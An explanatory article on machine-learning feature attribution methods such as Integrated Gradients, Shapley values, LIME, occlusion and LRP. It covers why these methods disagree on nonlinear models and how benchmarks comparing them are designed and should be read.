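# Comparing attribution methods across models and datasets: how explanation methods are tested and what makes the tests credible

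## What attribution methods compute and what a comparison measures

Attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input, such as a table column, a word or a pixel, contributed to it. Data scientists use these methods to debug models and to explain decisions to customers and managers. Dozens exist, and they often give different scores for the same prediction, so researchers test them against one another and against simpler alternatives.

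Suppose a bank's model scores loan applications from three columns of small numbers:

$$f = \min(\text{salary}, \text{savings}) + 0.3 \times \text{credit history}$$

An applicant with salary 1, savings 3 and credit history 2 scores 1.6, and the bank grants the loan. Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks and other differentiable models, credits salary with 1, savings with 0 and credit history with 0.6. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff, credits them with 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. Integrated Gradients therefore ranks salary first, while the Shapley value ranks credit history first. The example extends one in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), where the two methods divide the credit for a minimum as they do here.

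Both calculations are correct. We already know the model's whole formula, so inspecting it more closely won't show which ranking is right. To decide that, we first have to define "contribution" and specify what test a good attribution should pass.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always apply several explanation methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee counts it as a disagreement when two methods rank salary and credit score in opposite orders for loan approvals. Another had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

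### Models, features and attributions

Attribution methods treat a model as a function $f$ that turns $d$ input numbers $x_1, \dots, x_d$ into one output. A feature is one unit of the input, and the researcher chooses its size. In an image, it can be a pixel or a superpixel (a patch of similar neighbouring pixels), and in text, a fragment of a word or the whole word. An attribution is a list of $d$ numbers, one contribution $\phi_i$ for each feature. For a classifier, the output is the score or the probability of one class, and the choice between them can change the attribution.

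Many methods measure contributions against a reference input $x'$, often all zeros or the data mean. Several of them satisfy completeness, which means that the contributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. Completeness does not determine how this total is divided among the input features.

### How the methods work

The plain gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each feature, $\partial f/\partial x_i$. Gradient times input multiplies that slope by the feature's value, $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. Both methods take little compute, but they fail where the function has flattened out. Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-feature example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 between $x=0$ and $x=2$, but the slope at $x=2$ is zero, so both methods assign the only feature zero attribution there.

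Integrated Gradients avoids this by adding up the slopes along the straight line from the reference input to the actual one:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i f\bigl(z(\alpha)\bigr)\,d\alpha, \qquad z(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,x' + \alpha\,x$$

Here $z(\alpha)$ is the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line, and $\partial_i f$ is the slope of $f$ with respect to feature $i$.

In practice 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral. The result satisfies completeness.

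Shapley-value methods treat the features as players who join a team one at a time. A feature's score is the average change in output when it joins, over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. Few models accept an input with missing parts, so someone has to define $v$. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which defines $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the features in $S$. A common shortcut assumes that features are independent and fills the gaps with values from other data points. The number of subsets doubles with each extra feature, so exact calculation soon becomes infeasible for a general model and software relies on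 sampling. Tree models are an exception because the TreeSHAP algorithm exploits their structure.

Expected Gradients joins the two ideas. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, average Integrated Gradients over many reference inputs that they draw from the data $D$:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\ \alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

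Integrated Gradients is related to the Shapley value because it corresponds to the Aumann–Shapley rule, a method from economics for dividing the cost of a project among its participants.

LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*) explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the original model's behavior near the input. It makes many copies of the input, randomly dropping words from a text or greying out superpixels in an image. It then runs the original model on each copy and fits a linear model with few terms to the outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the input. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. Ribeiro et al. warn that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the original model is highly nonlinear even close to the input. Lundberg and Lee showed that the same kind of regression returns Shapley values when it uses a particular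 set of weights, and named this version KernelSHAP.

Occlusion, a simpler method, replaces one feature or patch and records the drop in output, $f(x) - f(x_{\text{without } i})$. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across an image to see whether a classifier had located the object or was using its surroundings. Occlusion misses redundant evidence. If either of two features alone is enough to push the output to its maximum, removing only one doesn't change the output, so both score zero.

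Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and passes it back through the network one layer at a time, keeping the total constant. In the basic rule of Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, neuron $k$ hands its relevance $R_k$ to its inputs in proportion to what each fed into it:

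$$R_{i\leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ the weight of the connection. They define LRP as a set of constraints, which several different rules can satisfy. Two papers that both report results for "LRP" may therefore have run different calculations.

DeepLIFT also works backwards, but on differences from a reference input. Its Rescale rule, introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), uses each neuron's change in output divided by its change in input, $\Delta y/\Delta x$, where a gradient method would use the slope. When a network computes the minimum of two inputs, Rescale gives all the credit to the smaller one, so the paper adds another rule, RevealCancel, for such cases. Sundararajan and colleagues object that both LRP and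 DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function, because the scores depend on how the function is implemented.

Grad-CAM applies to convolutional image networks. The last convolutional layer of such a network holds a stack of small maps $A^k$, each 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, describe. They average the gradient of the class score over each map to get a weight $\alpha_k$, then add up the weighted maps and set negative totals to zero:

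$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr)$$

$L$ is stretched to the size of the image to give a coarse heat map of the regions that favour the class. It omits evidence against the class, and its values do not add up to the output.

All but LRP and Grad-CAM give definite scores for the loan applicant once the settings are fixed:

| Method and settings | Salary | Savings | Credit history |
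|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Integrated Gradients, reference all zeros | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Integrated Gradients, reference (1, 0, 2) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected Gradients over those two references | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Shapley value, absent columns set to zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| LIME, absent columns set to zero, all combinations weighted equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
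| Occlusion, replacement zero | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule, reference all zeros | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

The problem comes from an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Here, salary adds nothing without savings. Occlusion assigns the same point to both features, so its scores total 2.6 for an output of 1.6. LIME's scores match the Shapley values here, but its fitted line predicts 1.35 for this applicant instead of 1.6. If the model were a plain weighted sum, all the rows measured from zero would be the same, except the plain gradient.

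### Rank correlation

Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 24 thought that the raw scores of different methods were not comparable. These data scientists look at which features come first, in what order and with what sign. Spearman's rank correlation, a common measure of agreement in order, correlates the features' ranks instead of their scores. It is 1 when two lists have the same order, -1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. In the table, the rank correlation is 1 between gradient times input and Integrated Gradients from zero, 0 between Integrated Gradients from zero and the Shapley value, and -1 between the Shapley value and occlusion, although these last two are both reasonable readings of the same short formula.

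Attribution methods also differ on real models. Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. On a neural network for COMPAS, a dataset with seven features about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants. On images, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 across pixels, while LIME and KernelSHAP reached 0.90 across superpixels. These figures measure only how closely the methods agree. Plain gradient and SmoothGrad agreed closely on the tabular data, as expected because both report slopes, but both could still be wrong.

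### Three meanings of "baseline"

Authors use the word "baseline" for three separate things, sometimes within one experiment.

A reference input is part of an attribution method. It represents the absence of information, and changing it changes the comparison being made. In the loan example, salary receives a credit of 1 when the reference is an applicant with nothing, but savings receives all the credit when the reference is an applicant with the same salary and credit history but no savings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) makes the same point with the function $x_1x_2$ and regards each answer as valid for its own comparison. A known side effect of using an all-black reference for images is that black pixels can never receive credit, because they do not differ from the reference.

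When researchers remove a feature to see whether the output changes, they have to replace it with something, such as zero, the mean, blur, noise or a value from another data point. That choice is part of the test, because replacing features with zeros is likely to favor a method that also uses zero as its baseline.

A baseline method is a simple method, such as gradient times input, that a new method should outperform. The weakest kind is an uninformed baseline, which produces an importance map without using the model, for example from random scores or an edge filter.

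Erion and colleagues used all three in one benchmark on synthetic data. Expected Gradients took its reference inputs from the data. The tests filled gaps using the mean, resampling and imputation, and random scores served as an uninformed baseline.

### Three questions a comparison can address

A researcher may want to know which features the model used, which features carry information about the target (what the model is meant to predict), or which explanation helps a person do something, such as spot a faulty model. The first question concerns faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model actually computes. The first two questions can have different answers, because a model can ignore an informative feature or use a suppressor variable, a feature that has no statistical link to the target but helps by cancelling noise in another feature.

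The choice of $v$ in a Shapley method affects whether the scores describe what the model used or where the information lies. Suppose the bank stores each salary in euros and in dollars, and the model uses only the euro column. If the method fills absent columns independently of the others, the dollar column scores zero, which is right as an account of what the model used. If it instead takes the expected output given the known columns, the two columns share the credit equally because the dollar value determines the euro value. This is a fair account of where the information lies. Sarpong and Commey call these versions interventional and conditional, and describe a standing dispute over them. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all purposes. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional one for risk management, because independent filling makes the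 model score combinations that never occur in the data.

A text classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined shows that the three questions can have different answers. It separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data, and LIME showed it relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The word therefore carried information about the target, though only within that collection, and a faithful explanation has to highlight it. A human annotator marking the evidence for atheism would never choose it, so a test against human annotations would give the faithful explanation a lower score, even though that explanation is the useful one for someone deciding whether to trust the classifier.

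Testing whether explanations are useful requires human participants. Ribeiro and colleagues found that non-experts could use LIME to pick which of two classifiers would generalise better. Selvaraju and colleagues found that explanations combining Grad-CAM with a finer gradient map helped untrained users recognise the stronger of two networks, even when both made the same prediction. Neither result shows that the scores were faithful to the model.

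### Why real data supply no answer key

Krishna and colleagues point out that most real applications lack ground truth, meaning a correct attribution that is known because someone built the data or the model to have it. For example, a bank's records show who repaid a loan, but not how much salary contributed to a model's score.

Full access to the model does not reveal the correct attribution either. A large network has too many weights for anyone to work out each input's contribution by reading them, and even a one-line formula does not determine how to divide credit between inputs that act jointly. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that, for the minimum of two inputs, it is "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

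The usual substitute is to remove the features that a method ranks highest and measure how the output changes, as deletion and insertion tests do. But the altered input may be out of distribution, or unlike anything in the training data, and the output may drop for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate three causes of a bad result: damage to the data, a fault in the model and a fault in the attribution method. They therefore turned to axioms.

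Because the bank's formula is known, it provides a partial answer key for judging attributions. If the table had a fourth column that the formula left out, any credit to that column would be an error by the standard of faithfulness. The correct credit for savings depends on how the key is defined. If every column in the formula should get credit, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline would be wrong to give savings none. But this applicant has savings to spare, so a small change in them would not affect the score. Under a key based on small changes, the Shapley value would be wrong to give savings any credit.

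### The parts of a comparison

Any comparison combines a set of methods, one or more models, one or more datasets, a metric and a rule for aggregating the results. Each of these choices can change which method ranks first.

"Method" here includes its settings. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist, including the output being explained, the granularity of the features, the reference input, how absent features are handled and the number of samples. They argue that disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only if these choices match. This is sound advice for diagnosing a disagreement, but it would be too strict as a rule for comparisons, since a practitioner choosing between LIME and Integrated Gradients is also choosing between their assumptions.

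The choice of model and dataset matters because disagreement between attribution methods varies with both. Krishna and colleagues found similar or greater disagreement on neural networks compared with logistic regression, a model built on a weighted sum of the features. They also found more disagreement on German Credit, which has twenty features for each of 1,000 loan applicants, than on COMPAS, which has seven. They suggest that having more features gives the methods more room to differ. A ranking of methods on a dataset with few features may therefore not hold on one with many.

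In the benchmark by Erion and colleagues, plain gradients scored far below Expected Gradients on one metric and close to it on another, even though the type of data was the same. The benchmark had 18 metrics, which kept or removed features by positive, negative or absolute score. When the test kept the features with the highest positive scores and filled the rest with the mean, plain gradients scored 0.096, random attributions 0.033 and Expected Gradients 3.731. When it ranked features by absolute score, plain gradients scored 0.838, random attributions 0.593 and Expected Gradients 0.906.

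Erion and colleagues' headline result depends on how they aggregated the metrics. Expected Gradients beat Integrated Gradients on 17 of the 18 metrics, and they reported a significant advantage from a binomial test ($p = 7.2\times10^{-5}$), which treats each metric as an independent coin toss and ignores the size of each win. One of the 17 wins was by 0.906 to 0.905, and the lead was about 2% on most of the metrics with signed scores. The metrics also overlap heavily because they test the same attributions with small variations in procedure, so 17 wins are much weaker evidence than wins in 17 independent experiments would be.

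## Theory: why the methods agree on linear models and separate on nonlinear ones

If a model is a weighted sum of its features, most attribution methods reduce to the same calculation, weight times value, so no test can rank them. The methods give different attributions when the output is nonlinear in a feature or when features interact. Functions of two features are enough to show these differences.

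### Three small functions

The scores below use all zeros as the reference input and set absent features to zero. Each pair gives the score of $a$, then of $b$.

| Function and input | Output | Plain gradient | Gradient times input | Occlusion | Integrated Gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2a+3b$ at (4, 1) | 11 | (2, 3) | (8, 3) | (8, 3) | (8, 3) | (8, 3) |
| $ab$ at (2, 3) | 6 | (3, 2) | (6, 6) | (6, 6) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
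| $\min(a+b,\,1)$ at (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

On the weighted sum, all the methods that measure contributions agree, and only the plain gradient puts $b$ ahead of $a$. The gradient isn't wrong, because one more unit of $b$ would add 3 and one more unit of $a$ only 2, even though $a$ supplied 8 of the 11 points. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) calls the slopes local attributions and the contributions global ones. Its example is an investor with $100,000 in a fund that multiplies money by 1.05 and $1,000 in one that multiplies it by 10. Most of the final capital comes from the first fund, but the next dollar should go into the second.

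For the product $ab$ at (2, 3), the slope for $a$ is 3, and multiplying it by $a$'s value of 2 gives 6. Occlusion also gives 6, because setting either factor to zero makes the output zero. Under both methods $b$ also scores 6, so the scores add up to 12, twice the output. Integrated Gradients averages the slope along the line from (0, 0) to (2, 3). The slope for $a$ rises steadily from 0 to 3, so its average is 1.5, and multiplying by 2 gives $a$ a score of 3. The Shapley value for $a$ is also 3, the average of the 0 it adds if it joins first and the 6 it adds if it joins second.

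The function $\min(a+b, 1)$ reaches its ceiling halfway along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). At (1, 1) the slope is zero, so gradient times input assigns zero to both features. Occlusion does too, because removing one feature leaves the output at 1. Integrated Gradients averages the slope along the line, which is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second. In the Shapley calculation, whichever feature is added first is credited with the full increase of 1.

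For someone who wants to know how much of the output would disappear without $a$, the correct answer is 6 for $ab$ and 0 for $\min(a+b,1)$. The scores of 3 and 0.5 are shares of a total, so they add up to the output when combined with the scores for $b$. Neither that property nor the difference between the methods on these functions is enough alone to show which method is better.

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value match in the table only because $a$ and $b$ play symmetrical roles. For $a^2b$ at (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives 2/3 and 1/3, while the Shapley value gives 1/2 each. Appealing to axioms can't settle which division to use. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that people justify the Shapley value as the unique method with certain good properties, yet apply it to models in many ways that give very different results.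 They argue that this makes the uniqueness theorem meaningless as a justification. They offer their own uniqueness result for Baseline Shapley, the version in the table, which sets absent features to a reference value.

### Sensitivity-n and Proposition 4

Ancona and colleagues turned these observations into a test. An attribution satisfies Sensitivity-$n$ if, for every set $S$ of $n$ features, the scores in the set add up to the drop in output when all of them become zero together:

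$$\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{S=0}) \qquad \text{for every } S \text{ with } |S| = n$$

Occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1 by construction. When $n$ is the total number of features, Sensitivity-$n$ is the same as completeness with an all-zero reference, so Integrated Gradients satisfies it. For the product $ab$, when $ab = 6$, the scores (6, 6) satisfy only Sensitivity-1 and the scores (3, 3) satisfy only Sensitivity-2.

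Their Proposition 4 covers gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule, occlusion and $\epsilon$-LRP, a version of LRP with a small constant that prevents division by zero. It states that all five satisfy Sensitivity-$n$ for every $n$ if and only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task's inputs, and that the five are then identical. The proof uses the paper's earlier result that $\epsilon$-LRP and DeepLIFT are both gradient times input with the slope of each neuron replaced. For a neuron that turns $z$ into $h(z)$, $\epsilon$-LRP replaces the slope with $h(z)/z$, and DeepLIFT replaces it with the Rescale rule's ratio of changes, $\Delta h/\Delta z$.

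1. Write the linear model as $f(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i + c$. The slope for feature $i$ is $w_i$, so gradient times input gives $w_i x_i$.
2. The slope is the same all along the line from zero to $x$. Its average is therefore $w_i$, and Integrated Gradients also gives $w_i x_i$.
3. A linear network has no bends, so $h(z)=z$ and both substitute slopes equal 1. $\epsilon$-LRP and DeepLIFT reduce to gradient times input.
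4. Setting feature $i$ to zero lowers the output by $w_i x_i$, which is the occlusion score.
5. Setting a whole set $S$ to zero lowers the output by $\sum_{i\in S} w_i x_i$. This is the sum of the scores, so Sensitivity-$n$ holds for every $n$.
6. For the converse, suppose the model is not linear. Then, the paper argues, there are two features whose joint removal has a different effect from the sum of their separate removals. Sensitivity-1 forces each score to equal the separate effect, and Sensitivity-2 forces the two scores to add up to the joint effect. One of the two conditions must fail.

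Step 6 wrongly assumes that every nonlinear model contains an interaction. The function $a^2+b$ is nonlinear but has no interaction. At (3, 1), occlusion and Integrated Gradients both give (9, 1), which accounts exactly for every possible removal, while gradient times input gives (18, 1). The function $|a|+b$ is a full counterexample, because it bends at zero but all five methods give $(|a|, b)$ and pass for every $n$. Sensitivity-$n$ detects interactions but can miss curvature in a single feature. The other direction of the proposition still holds, and it is the one that matters for comparisons, because it means a near-linear model cannot separate these methods.

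### Tests on image and text networks

On real networks no method passes for every $n$, so Ancona and colleagues measured how close each came. For each input and $n$, they drew 100 random sets of features and correlated the summed scores with the drops in output. They averaged the correlations over about a thousand inputs and repeated the test for $n$ from 1 to about 80% of the features.

| Dataset | Network | Test accuracy | Main finding |
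|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Fully connected, two hidden layers | 97.9–98.1% | With tanh units, gradient times input follows occlusion more closely than the other gradient-based methods do |
| MNIST | Convolutional | 98.6–99.1% | With sigmoid units, occlusion finds the strongest single pixels and Integrated Gradients the strongest large groups |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Convolutional, ReLU units | 80.5% | $\epsilon$-LRP equals gradient times input, as it does on every ReLU network |
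| ImageNet-type photographs | Inception V3 | 95.9% | Gradient-based methods often get the sign of a contribution wrong |
| IMDB (film reviews) | Fully connected, one hidden layer | 87.3% | All methods coincide, with the highest possible correlation at almost every $n$ |
| IMDB | LSTM, a recurrent network | 87.3% | DeepLIFT departs from Integrated Gradients |

In every experiment, occlusion's correlation fell steadily as $n$ grew, so which method scores best depends on how many features the test removes at once. Ancona and colleagues also deleted pixels in ranked order with the sigmoid network on MNIST. Occlusion's choices changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels Integrated Gradients' choices had the larger effect. They suggest that several white pixels in the middle of a digit may matter a great deal together even if each matters little individually.

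DeepLIFT failed on the LSTM because LSTMs multiply signals together, and the tested version of DeepLIFT does not satisfy completeness when that happens. Elsewhere, its results were close to those of Integrated Gradients and took less computation. $\epsilon$-LRP failed with sigmoid and softplus units because their output is not zero at $z=0$, so the ratio $h(z)/z$ can become very large when $z$ is near zero.

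Two features of the design limit these results. First, correlation doesn't depend on scale, so doubling all of a method's scores would not change its result. Second, the experiments always used zero as the replacement value, and this choice can change which method scores best, even on a linear model. In the MNIST experiments, the background had the value −1 and the pen strokes 1, so "removing" a pixel turned it mid-grey.

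### Measuring how nonlinear a model is

Anyone comparing methods first needs to know how far the model is from a weighted sum. The cheapest check is to add up the gradient-times-input scores and subtract the actual change in output from zero to the input:

$$\text{gap}(x) = \sum_i x_i\,\partial_i f(x) - \bigl[f(x)-f(0)\bigr]$$

Among the functions in the table at the start, the gap is 0 for $2a+3b$, 6 for $ab$ and −1 for $\min(a+b,1)$. A nonzero gap proves that the model is nonlinear somewhere between zero and the input.

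A gap of zero does not prove that a model is linear. The bank's formula, $\min(\text{salary}, \text{savings}) + 0.3\times\text{credit history}$, has a gap of zero even though salary and savings interact, because doubling all three columns doubles the output. For any function with this scaling property, the slopes stay the same along the line from zero to the input, so gradient times input and Integrated Gradients give identical scores. A ReLU network without additive bias terms also has this property, and for such a network $\epsilon$-LRP and DeepLIFT with a zero reference give the same scores too, however strongly the features interact. Researchers who find these four methods agreeing therefore cannot infer that the network is near-linear. They need to add occlusion or a Shapley method to the comparison.

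*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar gap for explanations that use concepts, such as "has wheels", instead of raw features. Its additivity error is the root-mean-square difference, over many inputs, between an output and the total of its concept scores plus a constant. The paper considers occlusion, gradient times input, and insertion, which adds one concept alone to an empty input. If the output is a weighted sum of the concepts plus a constant, all three methods give the same scores and the error is zero. Otherwise, the paper bounds the error using the curvature of the function and the size of the concept values. Insertion is useful alongside occlusion because their errors go in opposite directions. On $ab$, insertion gives (0, 0) and occlusion gives (6, 6). On $\min(a+b,1)$, insertion gives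 (1, 1) and occlusion gives (0, 0). With two features, the Shapley value is the average of the insertion and occlusion scores.

Curvature also yields a more general version of the agreement on linear models. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider any method with three properties. It satisfies completeness, it gives zero to features that never affect the output, and it is linear, which means that the attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. For inputs between 0 and 1, they prove that such a method gives

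$$\phi(x) = \nabla f(x_0)\odot(x-x') + r, \qquad \lVert r\rVert \le \tfrac{1}{2}L_x\,d\,M$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature, $x_0$ is any point in the input space, and $M$ is the largest norm of the matrix of second derivatives. $L_x$ bounds how much the attribution can change when the model changes slightly. With $x_0=x$ and a zero reference, the first term is gradient times input, and on a linear model $M=0$, so only this term remains. The theorem thus extends the agreement to new methods that satisfy its assumptions.

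The bound is less helpful as a measurement tool. It grows with the number of features $d$, and $M$ is the largest curvature anywhere in the input space, including regions without data. ReLU networks have no second derivative at their bends, so Taimeskhanov and Garreau smooth the network slightly, but the curvature at the bends grows as the smoothing decreases.

Other measures look at how much the slopes vary from one input to the next. *Jacobian-Based Interpretation of Nonlinear Neural Encoding Model* (2025) does this for models of brain activity and treats greater variation as greater nonlinearity. The variation is zero for a linear model, and it exposes both $|a|+b$ and the bank's formula, which the gap misses. *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2018) compares the slopes with the overall spread of the outputs:

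$$\mathrm{NLC} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Tr}\bigl(J(x)\,\mathrm{Cov}_x\,J(x)^{T}\bigr)}{\mathrm{Tr}(\mathrm{Cov}_f)}}$$

The matrix $J(x)$ contains the slopes at $x$, and the covariance matrices describe the spread of the inputs and of the outputs. The numerator is the spread the outputs would have if each local slope held across the whole dataset. A linear model scores 1, and a function with many steep ups and downs scores far higher. The paper does not present this as the correct definition of nonlinearity, and a later guide, also titled *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021), concludes that there is no single correct definition.

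Curvature and slope variation both flag $a^2+b$ as nonlinear, but occlusion and Integrated Gradients agree perfectly on it. To predict whether these two methods will disagree, it makes more sense to measure interactions directly, by removing pairs of features and subtracting the sum of their separate effects from their joint effect.

How far a method moves from the input also matters. *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) estimated the error of a linear approximation around 124 MNIST images and found that a trained ReLU network was locally linear to a certain degree. That would help explain why the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which both stay close to the input, often give similar results. The finding has little bearing on Integrated Gradients, which uses gradients along the whole path between the reference and the input.

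### Nonlinear tasks and nonlinear models

All of these measures apply to a trained model, which can be more or less linear than its task. If the target is $ab$ and someone fits a linear regression to it, the regression may predict poorly, but the methods will still agree on it because it is a weighted sum. Conversely, a flexible network can learn a nonlinear function from data that follow a straight line.

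The film reviews are the clearest example. The shallow network scored each word almost independently of the others, although one would expect the task to be nonlinear because whether a word is praise depends on its context. The LSTM had the same accuracy, 87.3%, but did not score words this way. A study of only the shallow network would have found no difference between the attribution methods, while DeepLIFT would have been found unreliable if only the LSTM had been tested.

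Training also affects how close a model is to linear around an input. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports the local linearity error of ImageNet classifiers on the same 10,000 validation images. The measure takes two slightly perturbed copies of an image and compares the model's loss on a blend of the copies with the same blend of their losses. Two models trained to resist small perturbations had errors about two orders of magnitude below that of an ordinarily trained one.

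Readers cannot tell from a label such as "nonlinear dataset" whether a comparison could have separated the methods. The trained model also needs checking in experiments that vary the rule behind synthetic data, because it may not have learned that rule.

### Methods as local approximations

Why do the methods separate in the particular way they do? Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give a common description of eight of them. Each replaces the model $f$ with a simple model $g$, here a weighted sum, that imitates $f$ on altered copies of the input $x_0$:

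$$g^* = \arg\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal{Z}}\ \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the set of simple models, $\xi$ is a random alteration drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{Z}$ (the neighbourhood), and the loss $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ approximates $f$. The weights of $g^*$ are the attribution.

Different neighbourhoods and losses produce the different methods. Adding Gaussian noise to the input and matching the slopes of $f$ gives SmoothGrad, and shrinking the noise to zero gives the plain gradient. Multiplying the whole input by a random factor between 0 and 1 instead gives Integrated Gradients, and keeping the factor close to 1 gives gradient times input. Switching features on and off, then fitting the outputs by squared error, gives LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion, depending on how much weight each combination gets. The eighth method, C-LIME, combines Gaussian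 noise with squared error. Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT do not fit the scheme.

From this description Han and colleagues derive a "no free lunch" theorem. Let $d(f,\mathcal{G})$ be the largest error, over all inputs, of the best simple model. However well an explanation imitates $f$ in one neighbourhood, there is another in which its largest error is at least $d(f,\mathcal{G})$. This is because, by the definition of $d$, every simple model has some input where its error is that large, and one can construct a neighbourhood that contains this input. The loss need only be zero exactly when $g$ matches $f$ throughout the neighbourhood. If $f$ is itself a weighted sum, then $d=0$ and the bound is trivial.

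This result is weak on its own, because the bad neighbourhood may consist of inputs that nobody will ever feed to the model, and the theorem gives no reason to think that two common methods will swap ranks on a realistic test. The experiments are more persuasive. Han and colleagues trained a neural network with three hidden layers on World Health Organization data to predict countries' life expectancy from 20 features. They then altered the features that each method ranked lowest, which should change the prediction little if the method is good. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best when they set those features to zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when they added Gaussian noise. Each group of methods did best on the test that altered the input in a similar way to the methods themselves, and the pattern held for a second dataset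 on home-equity loans.

Han and colleagues also propose a test for choosing among methods. If the model is itself a weighted sum, the explanation should recover it. On continuous data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the weights $w_i$ and pass, while the other five methods return $w_i x_i$ and fail unless modified. For continuous data, they therefore recommend methods that recover the weights. This rule is sensible for someone who wants to predict the effects of small changes, but it does not suit the investor who wants to know where the capital came from, because that answer is $w_i x_i$.

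The paper also objects to on–off methods, and this objection is harder to dismiss. If a model computes $\sin(wx)$ and the input makes $wx$ a multiple of $\pi$, the output is zero with or without the feature. Switching the feature on and off therefore shows no effect, although the output varies in between.

### Impossibility theorems

The no-free-lunch theorem concerns how well an explanation imitates a model, whereas *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) concerns what a user hopes to infer from a score. The paper proves that, for moderately rich classes of models, any complete and linear attribution method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are complete and linear, and neural networks easily form a rich enough class.

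Suppose two models each have a single feature, $a$. The first computes $f_1(a)=a$. The second, $f_2$, rises from 0 to 2 as $a$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to 1 at $a=1$ and keeps falling. With the reference at 0 and the input at $a=1$, both outputs rise from 0 to 1, so completeness requires the score of $a$ to be 1 in both models. But a small increase in $a$ from the input raises the output of $f_1$ and lowers that of $f_2$. A user who sees only the score must predict the same direction of change for both models, and will be wrong about one. The same problem arises with many features when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, because linearity means each function keeps the score it would have alone.

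The argument needs three assumptions. The method must be complete and linear. The model class must be flexible enough that a model's behaviour near the input does not determine its behaviour further away. The reference must lie outside the region the user cares about, so that the model can vary between the two. Linear models violate the second assumption. With a weighted sum, the user can safely infer the sign of the slope from the score and the direction from reference to input.

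The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient because the gradient is not complete, and here it correctly gives slopes of 1 and −2. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely, then running the model repeatedly to solve it. For example, to find out what happens when $a$ increases slightly, one can increase $a$ slightly and see how the output changes.

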